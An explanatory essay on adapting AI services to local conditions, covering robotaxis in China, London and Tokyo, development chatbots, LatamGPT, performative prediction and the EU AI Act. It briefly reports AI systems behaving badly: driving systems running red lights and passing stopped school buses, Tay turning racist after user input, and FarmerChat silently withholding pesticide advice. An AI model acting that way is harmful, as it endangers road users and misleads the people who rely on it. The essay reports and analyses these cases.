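Two days into the rollout, 电动知家 described owners' videos of cars running red lights and crossing solid lines. It also reported that the blogger with the seven earlier violations had reversed into a guardrail. The post is a weak source because it gives little detail about where or how most of these incidents happened.

Commenters it cites blamed Tesla's reliance on cameras alone and its small amount of Chinese training data. Many Chinese manufacturers add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These extra sensors might well detect a dark obstacle or a low post, but they would not show whether a car may turn right at a red light. The commentary from 人民网 quotes an engineering professor, Yang Shichun, who considers neither approach best in every situation and expects them to converge.

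Tesla's Chinese rivals also have many more local cars to learn from. In the first nine months of 2026, 73 percent of new cars in China had Level 2 assistance, and 40 percent had a version that follows a planned route. If a rival handles a Shanghai junction better than Tesla, the reason could be its sensors, its data or its extra time on Chinese roads.

### Why videos cannot give a violation rate

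To say whether Tesla's system breaks the rules more often than a rival's, or less often than it did in 2025, a researcher would need this figure for each:

violation rate = number of violations ÷ distance driven

Videos posted by owners show some of a system's violations but almost none of the distance it drives, so the number of clips is a poor measure of how often it breaks the rules. Suppose that 1,000 owners each drive 50 kilometres in the first weekend and that the system breaks a rule once every 100 kilometres. There would be 500 violations, and 20 might appear online. If the system broke rules a tenth as often, there would be 50 violations, and owners could still post 20 of them.

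The number of violations recorded also depends on when the person in the driving seat takes over. Suppose the software makes ten mistakes on a route. A cautious tester who takes over before eight of them have any consequences records two violations, while a tester who wants to see what the car will do takes over only twice and records eight. The same software looks four times worse in the second test. The seven violations that one blogger recorded with the earlier version depend on choices like these. Comparing Tesla's system with its rivals would also require the distance driven and a count for the rival systems on the same roads.

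These reports still show what can go wrong. Several testers independently mentioned trouble with lanes and right turns, so engineers have good reason to check those first. To measure how often things go wrong, testers would need to drive each car many times over the same fixed route, follow the same rule for when to intervene, and record every kilometre. Manufacturers have far more data than any tester, but they choose what to publish. According to AsiaOne, Reuters has found that Tesla exaggerated its safety statistics, including a claim to be ten times safer than human drivers, and used them to persuade European regulators.

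### Waymo in Tokyo and London

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis and so cannot rely on a customer to correct mistakes. It announced its move into Tokyo in December 2024 and into London in October 2025. Its usual preparation has five steps:

1. People drive the cars round the city while sensors record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, from which Waymo builds a detailed map.
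2. They continue driving by hand, to collect examples of how local people behave on the road.
3. Engineers replay the recordings in simulation and alter them, for instance by making a cyclist swerve, to test the software on events that are rare in real traffic.
4. The software drives on public roads with a trained specialist at the wheel.
5. Waymo obtains the permits it needs, removes the specialist and admits passengers.

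Waymo does not assume that a map or a driving habit from one country will work in another. In August 2026, despite years of driverless operation, it was about to begin mapping and tests with specialist drivers in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The mapping deals with signs and markings, and the tests deal with driving habits.

Waymo had run public services only in cities where traffic drives on the right, but in Tokyo and London it drives on the left. In 2025, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began driving Waymo's cars manually in central districts of Tokyo. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) presents London's medieval street plan, crowded with buses, cyclists and pedestrians who cross where they like, as a test for autonomous cars. British law mostly allows pedestrians to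 do this, so a car there cannot treat such crossings as exceptions.

Companies could get permission earlier in Tokyo than in London. Japan has had a permit for Level 4 services since April 2023, before Waymo arrived, so the lack of a legal route cannot explain the time Waymo has spent preparing in Tokyo. Britain opened its permit route for driverless passenger services only in May 2026. Until then, no robotaxi company could have carried the public in London without a human on board, however good its software.

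Even after May, a robotaxi's legal permission was a poor guide to its driving ability. Uber and the British company Wayve began London's first robotaxi service in early September 2026, with a driver in the seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human, and that the companies did not use the new driverless route. A company might choose the familiar licence because it was convenient or because its cars still needed watching, so the driver's presence reveals little about the software.

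Waymo had hoped to be first. In February 2026, it still listed Tokyo and London among the cities where it was preparing a service, and in June, AFP's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) described Wayve and Uber as racing to beat it. Approval explains the wait in London up to May. Any wait since then could be due to the software, the permit application or the company's own caution, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

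### How far a driving system generalises

The best evidence that a driving system can work in new places comes from the United States. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but did not open fully in San Francisco and Los Angeles until 2024. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and Miami in January 2026. In September, the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) described the technology as already available in many American cities.

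Getting the driving system to work in later cities took much less time than in the first, although Phoenix has wide, dry streets and San Francisco has fog, steep hills and trams. Most of what the software had learned about pedestrians, braking distances and other cars must therefore have carried over, which is a serious objection to the idea that every place needs its own AI.

American cities share a language, similar road signs and the same side of the road, so Waymo's record there is better evidence of how a system handles new streets and weather than of how it handles different national rules. Waymo also maps each city and chooses where its cars may go. Its record shows that a system can generalise after this preparation, but not that it can work anywhere without it.

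Robotaxis can also break rules that are the same in every city they serve. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars had passed its stopped buses, and Waymo recalled the software. The district knew because its buses carry cameras. Similar mistakes elsewhere might have gone unrecorded, so a fault first noticed in a new city may have existed before the cars arrived there.

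Chinese robotaxis are also spreading abroad. Baidu says its service, Apollo Go, had reached 28 cities worldwide by the second quarter of 2026 and had driven more than 240 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu began tests in Switzerland in June and in London, with Uber and Lyft as partners, in July. Baidu plans to open the London service to the public in 2027.

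London could then provide the matched comparison that medical AI lacks, because British, American and Chinese systems would drive on the same streets, under the same law and among the same cyclists. If regulators required the companies to count collisions and human takeovers in the same way, the results could show whether a system that learned to drive in London has a lasting advantage there.

### The taxi drivers of Wuhan

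Robotaxis can also face opposition that has little to do with how they drive. In 2024, Baidu was expanding its service in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where ride-hailing apps had been reducing taxi drivers' incomes for years. In late June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, notes that the letter was more about the apps than about robotaxis, but people online argued mostly about the robotaxis.

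A couple of weeks later, a Baidu car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The public disagreed about who was to blame. The argument about jobs still kept growing and became one of the most discussed topics on Chinese social media.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also heard a more dramatic version, in which taxi drivers paralysed the service by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. He searched for evidence of such a "strike" and found none.

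| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The taxi company's letter | Public document |
| The collision with a pedestrian | Public reports |
| Anger online about jobs | Public posts and discussion |
| The drivers' "strike" | Hearsay, with no documentation |
| The effect on officials' views | Private accounts from several people in Chinese AI policy |

Sheehan is fairly confident about the last item because several influential people told him the same thing independently. He also ran informal surveys in which about 12 Chinese policy specialists ranked seven risks from AI. They ranked its effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. The sample was small and China's job market was also weak during those years, so the surveys cannot show how much of the change was due to Wuhan. Sheehan himself finds the effect out of proportion to the event.

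The consequences showed more in national policy than in Wuhan. China's plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to employment, and a later standard gave voluntary guidance on conducting them. Baidu stayed in Wuhan, and its 3,000-square-kilometre service area there became its largest fully driverless one in China. Better driving might have prevented the collision, but a more capable robotaxi would threaten taxi drivers' incomes more. In Tokyo, a taxi company supplies the drivers for Waymo's tests, which at least gives one established firm a reason to want the project to succeed.

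A technical failure, not public anger, eventually stopped the Wuhan service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's cars halted on main roads, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology commentator. It describes rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, though police said nobody was injured. According to the article, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a precaution. Baidu had not published the cause by September.

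Waymo's cars had also stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled the traffic lights, but they returned to service the next day. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorisations for months and restored them in July. Cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. The two failures had different causes, so the contrast does not prove that Chinese regulators are stricter. A draft national standard completed in June addresses the fault the article describes, by requiring cars to handle a lost connection safely with their onboard systems.

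## How services change after they reach new users

Robotaxi companies can test in a new city for months before they carry passengers. Makers of chatbots and speech tools more often release an early version and fix problems as they appear, so their accounts show how contact with local users changes a service. In June and July 2025, Dennison and colleagues interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts, who link the developers with users and field staff. Together, the interviewees had worked on all eight services in the study, which operate in 18 languages.

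| Service | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Answers farmers' questions about livestock in India | Under 500 users |
| FarmerChat | Gives farming advice in India, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria | About 15,000 farmers |
| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' health questions by text message in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria | About 350,000 women |
| CataractBot | Answers questions from cataract patients in India | About 2,000 patients |
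| ASHABot | Answers questions from community health workers in India | About 5,000 workers |
| ReadAI (a pseudonym) | Assesses how well children read aloud in India and Colombia | About 5,000 children |
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans for teachers in India | About 1,100 teachers |
| LegalTranslateAI (a pseudonym) | Drafts translations of court judgments in India and Bangladesh | About 120,000 judgments |

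The researchers found six factors that shaped these services: language, institutions, safety, the task, users' demographics and the professional domain. The task includes practical conditions such as background noise, and the domain determines which sources count as reliable. Interviews can show where teams spent their effort, but not how much each factor contributed to a service's success.

Two of the researchers had worked on services in the study (CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot), though neither took part in the interviews. A bigger limitation is that the study included only services with active users. Teams whose services had failed might have described much the same adaptations.

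### From word lists to new models

Most teams began with the prompt, because changing it takes almost no work. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used several local words for "fever" that VetBot did not recognise, so its developers added them to the prompt. The developers could not keep up as more such words appeared, so they asked users to speak "standard Tamil" instead.

FarmerChat had more resources and a similar problem in Bihar, where farmers mix Bhojpuri words into their Hindi. Its team and local speakers compiled a glossary of these words, which the service now converts into Hindi before the model processes the question. This was much easier than training a Bhojpuri model, and it worked because models already handled Hindi fairly well. But a glossary can't do much about unfamiliar grammar or pronunciation. Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, has also refined small language models for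 Bhojpuri, Kikuyu and other languages, according to CGAP, a research group that works on finance for poor people. By March 2026, the service could match thousands of local crop names to standard ones, using more than 10 million questions from farmers (Devex's *AI for agriculture* describes the process).

Another fairly cheap method is to divide the work between models. GPT-4 wrote good lesson plans for Shiksha Copilot in English but performed poorly in Kannada, the main language of the Indian state of Karnataka. Sarvam 2B, an Indian model, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. So the developers had GPT-4 write each plan and Sarvam translate it. Commercial translation software worked for short sentences but not for whole lesson plans, so they also trained an Indian model on long academic passages.

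Checking the results was the larger burden. In each state, teachers had to review about 800 plans for each of six grades, or about 4,800 in total. If each plan took 15 minutes, that would be 1,200 hours of work, and they would have to repeat it whenever the curriculum changed. One of the domain experts thought this threatened the project's future.

Developers can also give local documents priority over a model's general knowledge. The government of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming and does not want services to recommend chemicals, so for farmers there FarmerChat searches only the state's documents, not its general collection. This small technical change alters which answers count as correct. FarmerChat will not tell farmers about a pesticide that might help their crops, and it would be more honest to tell them that its advice follows state policy.

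A collection of documents also needs constant upkeep. When Rajasthan began paying families who had a baby girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about the scheme until experts saw from its logs that the policy was missing and added it. Retrieval can also go wrong. VetBot gave farmers treatments for goats when they asked about lambs, because the Tamil term for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*.

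ReadAI needed a new speech model because existing speech recognition worked poorly for children and was designed to guess what a speaker meant, so it would have corrected the mistakes that ReadAI is supposed to detect. Its parent organisation collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, or roughly 50 seconds per child, and 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling 33,000 samples. The first recordings came from noise-cancelling microphones. A model trained on them did badly in the noisy places where assessments happen, so the team had to collect data again. The resulting model runs on the assessor's own device without an internet connection.

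PROMPTS went through several of these stages. In 2019, Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan organisation that runs it, introduced a program that sorted mothers' messages by urgency and could send pre-written replies, according to IDRC, a Canadian development funder. Jacaranda Health completed its own Swahili language model in 2024. *Model Card for UlizaLlama3* describes one version, made by further training Meta's Llama on 11.3 gigabytes of text and 66,280 instruction-response pairs. Staff also labelled about 100,000 messages to train a separate program that detects emergencies. The AI handles about 80 percent of the nearly 12,000 questions PROMPTS receives each day, leaving roughly 2,400 for staff.

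Commercial models eventually outperformed the Swahili model. One of its developers told Dennison and colleagues that waiting a year for GPT to improve could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. That is a reasonable defence of building a model with a short useful life, provided there is money to replace it.

The teams' local test data may stay useful for longer than their models. FarmerChat keeps a set of checked transcripts of farmers' speech and tests every new speech recogniser against them. The scoring penalises errors in agricultural terms most heavily, because mistaking *masoor* (red lentils) for "mushroom" changes the farmer's question. With this test, the team can replace a model quickly and still check whether the new one recognises farmers' speech better.

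### Adapting a global model or training a local one

Governments face the same choice between buying and building a model, but with much larger budgets. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as a kind of infrastructure, with uses from ordinary citizen services to sensitive state functions. A government might sensibly buy a model for citizen services and build its own for sensitive functions, since a foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw.

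The best-documented recent attempt is LatamGPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinated with more than sixty institutions. Its training material included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings (2025). Its developers built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 230 billion words, although some news reports called it entirely home-grown.

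They released the model in June 2026 without any test results, so a language-model researcher ran some. The table shows the results that vgaraujov, in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, reports for LatamGPT, the Llama model it came from and two newer global models. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

| | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
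|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion | 31 billion | 27 billion |
| Latin American knowledge | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Reasoning in Spanish | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| School mathematics in Spanish | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |

The regional training raised the model's score on local knowledge by 1.9 percentage points, or about 2,000 more correct answers out of 104,847. It also seems to have lowered the model's score in Spanish reasoning by nearly 16 points. Models often lose old abilities when developers train them on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

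vgaraujov argues that the newer models did worse on local knowledge because their training data lacked the relevant facts. The table suggests another explanation. LatamGPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, but the original Llama model already beat it by 6.3 without any of the regional training. Most of the lead therefore came from Llama, perhaps because a model more than twice as large can store more obscure facts. A large model from 2026 might beat LatamGPT even on Latin American knowledge, but the comparison didn't include one. The same project also wrote the knowledge test, which may favour the sources its model learned from.

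*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) finds that national models help support low-resource languages but do not always serve their intended users as well as their promoters claim. It also warns that developers who act on this claim without testing it may neglect safety.

vgaraujov suggests that the regional texts may be worth more than the model, because any model could look things up in them. The comparison did not test this, but FarmerChat already works in much this way. For most services, then, a strong global model with good local documents seems the better starting point. Training makes more sense if existing models barely support the language, or if the service must work offline.

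### Staff, branding and official backing

A service can answer well in the local language and still attract few users. Many farmers distrusted Facebook advertisements for FarmerChat because they assumed a free service must be a scam. PROMPTS avoided this by signing agreements with Kenyan county governments before each launch and using the county's name instead of its own, so the messages mothers received looked like they came from a government service.

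Teachers refused to consider Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans, however good, unless the plans followed the official format, because teachers also submit their plans to supervisors. Telangana and Karnataka require different formats. Once the format was right, a launch by the education minister made more teachers aware of the service, and mentors who already worked with schools helped them use it.

Whether human back-up worked also depended on how much time staff had. When CataractBot cannot answer a patient, it passes the question to the patient's doctor, and patients expect doctors to take a while. ASHABot passed difficult questions to local experts who were busy with other work, and their replies often came after the health worker had looked elsewhere or left the patient without advice. The ASHABot team had also assumed that health workers who used WhatsApp would need no training, but later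 found that many did.

VetBot, which relied on volunteers and had no institutional partner, stayed under 500 users. Dennison and colleagues attribute its low uptake largely to this lack of support. But VetBot was also one of the newest services, and it ran as a web app because setting up a WhatsApp business account took too long. ReadAI launched in the same year and reached about 5,000 children, so age alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers could test the effect of support properly by randomising it, as the flood-alert trial in Bihar did with its volunteers. PROMPTS, for example, could include the county's name in a random half of its first messages.

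Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* claims that FarmerChat now has more than a million users in five countries, compared with the 15,000 farmers in the 2025 study. Devex reports a million downloads, and many people download an app without using it much, so part of the growth may come from a change in what Digital Green counts. Digital Green also introduces the app to existing groups, such as women's self-help groups, whose members can learn together.

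### When a model shapes its own data

Once people use a service, their behaviour becomes data for the next version. PROMPTS receives thousands of questions a day, and its developers can use them to update the model every six or twelve months. But by then mothers may have learned which questions it answers well and stopped asking the others, so each new model would be trained on data that the previous model helped to produce.

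Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of this feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe retraining as follows:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ(now))

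- θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, so θ(now) is the current model and θ(next) is its replacement.
- Z is one piece of data, such as a customer's details and whether the customer repaid the loan.
- loss(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model with settings θ is about that piece of data.
- D(θ(now)) is the mix of data that arises while people use the current model. In ordinary machine learning, this mix does not depend on the model.

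A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. An invented example, based on one of theirs, shows how a service can become stable in this sense. Suppose that 70 percent of viewers in a region choose local films over foreign ones. A streaming service promotes whatever it expects people to choose, and each point by which its prediction exceeds 50 percent raises the actual share 0.2 points above the original 70 percent. The first model predicts 70 percent, which raises the share to 74. The next model predicts 74 percent, and the share rises to 74.8. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual share soon converge at 75 percent.

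An outsider would find that the service predicts local taste perfectly, even though its own promotion accounts for 5 of the 75 percentage points. Predicting about 83 percent would push the real share to nearly 77 and reduce the average squared error further, because lopsided choices are easier to predict. High accuracy after a few rounds of retraining is therefore weak evidence that a service has adapted to a culture, because the service may have changed the culture instead. In the earlier experiment, AI suggestions made Indians write more like Americans, which shows how this could happen with language.

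Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. In the film example, if each one-point rise in the prediction raised the share of viewers choosing local films by more than a point, predictions would keep rising until everyone watched local films. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that with strong feedback, a single stable model may not exist. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), however, finds that retraining tends towards the factors in outcomes that do not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is stronger. In the film example, that factor is the viewers' original preference.

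### The dialect speakers who leave

Poor performance can also change the data by driving people away. Suppose that 30 percent of a voice assistant's 1,000 users speak a dialect. The assistant interprets 60 percent of their requests correctly, and 95 percent of everyone else's. Each month, half of the dialect speakers and 10 percent of the others leave, and nobody new joins.

| Months after launch | Dialect speakers | Other users | Dialect speakers' share | Requests understood |
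|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 150 | 630 | 19% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 75 | 567 | 12% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 38 | 510 | 7% | 92.6% |

The share of requests understood rises by eight points, although the model has not improved for anyone. A manager who saw only the last column would think the launch was going well. If the company retrained the model on its logs, only about 7 percent of the users in the data would speak the dialect, so the new model might understand them even less. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve in this way while a shrinking minority gets worse service.

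Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, include new arrivals in their model of the process. For each group:

users next month = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

If 30 dialect speakers and 70 others join every month, dialect speakers make up 11 percent of users after three months, and their share eventually settles at about 8 percent. New arrivals keep the group from disappearing but do not restore its original share. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew with each retraining, and after 500 rounds one group contributed almost no data.

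One way to avoid losing minority users is to train the model to do well on the examples it gets most wrong, instead of on the average example. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful because few voice assistants ask about dialect. In a test with paid online workers who used an autocomplete tool, this method made minority users more satisfied. But it needs some data from the minority, so a company should apply it before most of those users have left. It may also give too much weight to recordings that nobody could understand.

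VetBot's request for standard Tamil could start the same process. Farmers who can switch to standard Tamil will do so, and the others may give up. Either way, the logs will contain less dialect, so the problem will seem to have gone away. No published figures show how many farmers left, so this is only a plausible risk. FarmerChat's glossary instead gives farmers a reason to keep using Bhojpuri words, because questions containing those words get useful answers. A developer who cannot afford a glossary could at least record which questions the service failed to interpret and ask former users why they stopped.

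### XiaoIce and Tay

XiaoIce, a chatbot from before the current generation of AI, is an example of feedback. Microsoft launched it in China in May 2014 as a companion for casual conversation. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that it mostly replied by searching a database of earlier exchanges. At first these came from social networks and forums. Microsoft then added XiaoIce's own conversations, which included more than 30 billion pairs of messages by May 2018. By then, 70 percent of its replies came from its own past conversations.

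In March 2016, Microsoft tried a similar idea on Twitter in the United States with a chatbot called Tay. According to one report in Fortune (2016), the company wanted to see whether XiaoIce's success would carry over to a "radically different cultural environment". Microsoft said Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it, according to another Fortune report (2016) published at the launch. Tay was soon producing racist and misogynist messages. Microsoft took it down and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

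XiaoIce and Tay differed in too many ways besides their users to support the contrast people have drawn between Chinese and American users. Microsoft filtered XiaoIce's database to keep only replies that suited its character. XiaoIce had also been in use for almost two years when Tay launched. It learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who organised a campaign of abuse. A technology journalist quoted by the ethics centre at Santa Clara University made a similar point about the online environment.

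XiaoIce and another chatbot, BabyQ, also got into trouble, but for answers that an American company would hardly have treated as failures. In 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging app QQ after the chatbot said its "China dream is to go to America" (Darrow, 2017, *Uh Oh*). Tencent also removed BabyQ, which had said that it did not love the Communist Party.

It would be better to compare the same design in China and the United States, and Microsoft came close to doing this. It launched a version of XiaoIce in the United States in August 2016, five months after Tay, and still listed the country among XiaoIce's markets in July 2018. This suggests that Tay's design mattered more than its users' nationality, but the evidence is not conclusive because Microsoft had learned from Tay's failure before launching XiaoIce there.

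### When adaptation fixes a stereotype

Microsoft gave XiaoIce a different personality in each region. To choose one for the Chinese app WeChat, it studied the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" users were young women. Microsoft therefore made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

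The data do not support that step. If most polite users are young women, it does not follow that users want to talk to one, or that young women are always sympathetic. The choice of character affected later data, because Microsoft kept only the replies that suited it and XiaoIce drew most of its new replies from old ones. A rough generalisation from one analysis became part of a service with, by Microsoft's count, 660 million users.

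Any adaptation to a group carries some of this risk, because people within a country or region differ so much. FarmerChat's developers noticed that women often used everyday words for farm machinery and men more often used technical ones. Recognising both kinds of word helps everybody. But if the service gave women simpler answers because of this finding, the answers would be too simple for many of them, and their next questions might well be simpler too.

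Even an unadapted model has built-in cultural assumptions. When Shiksha Copilot's developers asked for examples of foods that contain certain vitamins, the model suggested Caesar salad, which few children in rural India have ever eaten. The developers changed the prompt to ask for Indian examples and divided Karnataka into north, south and coast, because dialect, food and climate differ between these regions. Each lesson plan offers several regional examples for the teacher to choose from.

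This is a good way to limit stereotyping because somebody who knows the children makes the final choice, but it still depends on the list of options. Diets in India also vary with religion and caste, so a dish that suits the region may not suit every family in the class. Dennison and colleagues report that the teams worked hard to prevent inaccurate or dangerous answers, but did not address biases about culture, caste and identity because they were short of time and money.

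## Which rules should be general and which local

Developers who adapt an AI service to a place also have to decide whose rules it will follow there. A general rule applies wherever a company offers the service, and a local rule applies only in one place. Some choices are easy. A robotaxi has to keep left in London and right in San Francisco, and a chatbot should not help anyone make nerve gas anywhere. Most arguments are about rules between these extremes, such as what a chatbot may tell people about their king, their country's history or a pregnancy.

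A general rule can be wrong for some places. Suppose every chatbot had to answer medical questions by telling people to see a doctor. In London, someone might have to make a phone call and wait. The community health workers who use ASHABot in Rajasthan get 23 days of basic training and often work far from any doctor, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*. The same rule would remove one of their few sources of advice.

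If each country writes its own rules, people can lose protection when they cross a border, and small developers may be unable to comply with all of them. Governments can also use local rules to hide things. "Follow local law" is good advice about emergency numbers and privacy, but it also means obeying laws against insulting a ruler.

### Rights, cultures and governments

The case for general rules usually rests on human rights. OpenAI's localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), calls human safety and human rights "paramount to OpenAI's mission". People have much the same interest in not being spied on or persecuted wherever they live, so a company that serves many countries has no good reason to protect only some of its users. But people who agree about rights in the abstract often disagree about how to apply them, and then the decision falls to whoever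 writes the rule, in this case an American company. Treaties have more legitimacy but bind only the states that join. According to Computer Weekly, no Gulf state took part in negotiating the first international treaty on AI, although they could have.

Cultural pluralists want the people who use a service to shape its values. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2026), a field study of a chatbot for community health workers, warns that language models may impose Western norms and calls it "crucial to center the voices and values of community health workers". But people who share a culture disagree, and some have more power than others. One health worker asked ASHABot whether there should be child marriage. In a village where most families accept the practice, an answer that fitted local values would harm a girl who was not part of the conversation. Indian law prohibits child marriage,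 so in this case a national rule protects her against a local custom.

Supporters of national control point out that governments are responsible for schools, hospitals and courts, and that voters in a democracy can remove them. No foreign company has such a mandate. OpenAI says governments "want sovereign AI they can build with us". However, not every government answers to voters. Discussing OpenAI's plans in the United Arab Emirates, the head of a political consultancy told Computer Weekly: "Any restriction to free speech that applies today would also apply to OpenAI."

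These positions are easier to reconcile if a rule can be split into its aim, the facts it depends on and the measure it requires. People in two countries may share an aim and still need different measures.

### A common law that requires local data

The European Union's AI Act is one law for all member states, and it requires developers to take local conditions into account. Article 10(4) covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or help diagnose disease. As far as the system's purpose requires, its data must suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. For the eye-screening program in Thailand, the setting might include the region's patients, the dim rooms, the way nurses took photographs and the clinics' use of the program for screening.

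Under Article 42(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities presume that a system meets the requirements of Article 10(4) if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. This makes compliance easier to prove and gives companies a reason to collect local data. But the presumption covers only that duty and does not show that the system is accurate or benefits anyone.

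The Act does not define how large a "setting" is. If it is a whole country, data from a few university hospitals might qualify for the presumption and still misrepresent a rural clinic. But a small developer could never collect enough data if a setting were a single hospital. As noted earlier, a model retrained for one hospital can fail at another, which suggests that the narrower reading is often medically right, but it would be very expensive.

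Local data also cannot fix problems elsewhere in the service, such as the long journey to a Thai hospital. Article 27 of the Act comes closer to addressing these by requiring some organisations, mainly public bodies, to assess how their own use of high-risk systems might affect people's rights.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the Council of the EU (2026), they were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

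| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Each member state has at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or with others | 2 August 2027 |
| Data suit the setting, for listed uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Data suit the setting, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement seems not to cover Article 42, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. But the article's presumption of compliance is of little use until the duty to comply takes effect.

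During the transition, the law may discourage the kind of adaptation that Article 10(4) is supposed to encourage. The new duties do not apply to a type and model of system whose first unit went on sale anywhere in the EU before the deadline, unless its design changes significantly. A company that sold an applicant-ranking program to one Irish firm in November 2027 could therefore, it seems, sell the unchanged program to Greek firms in 2029 without showing that its data suited Greece. If it significantly redesigned the program for Greek applicants, it would have to comply in full.

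On some matters, the Act sets only a minimum. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows member states to keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. By contrast, the July amendment imposes an EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material but allows defences in national law, for instance for authorities investigating such crimes. A general minimum with local additions works well when more protection for one person places little burden on others. It works less well for speech, because a law that protects a king from insult also restricts criticism of him.

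### OpenAI's fixed and adjustable rules

Most ordinary conversations with a chatbot fall outside the high-risk category, so the company largely decides how much the answers vary between countries. OpenAI applies what it calls red lines to every deployment, including versions it makes with governments. It says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life, and commits to protecting users' privacy.

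For products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, the company promises more:

- Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the "substance or balance of facts".
- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.
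- The company will also identify any information it adds.

The distinction between consumer products and other deployments could matter a great deal. On the day OpenAI published this policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was adapting a version of ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. If so, it may not count as a consumer product, and only the red lines would clearly apply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, one source said the UAE wanted the chatbot to take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices when content broke local law.

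Estonia is a much easier case. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to secondary schools there, starting with 10th and 11th graders that September. A later pilot adds the local curriculum and teaching approaches. An organiser of AI Leap, the Estonian schools programme, told The Innovator that Estonian scientists had helped develop the product and that it was meant to support pupils' learning without doing the work for them.

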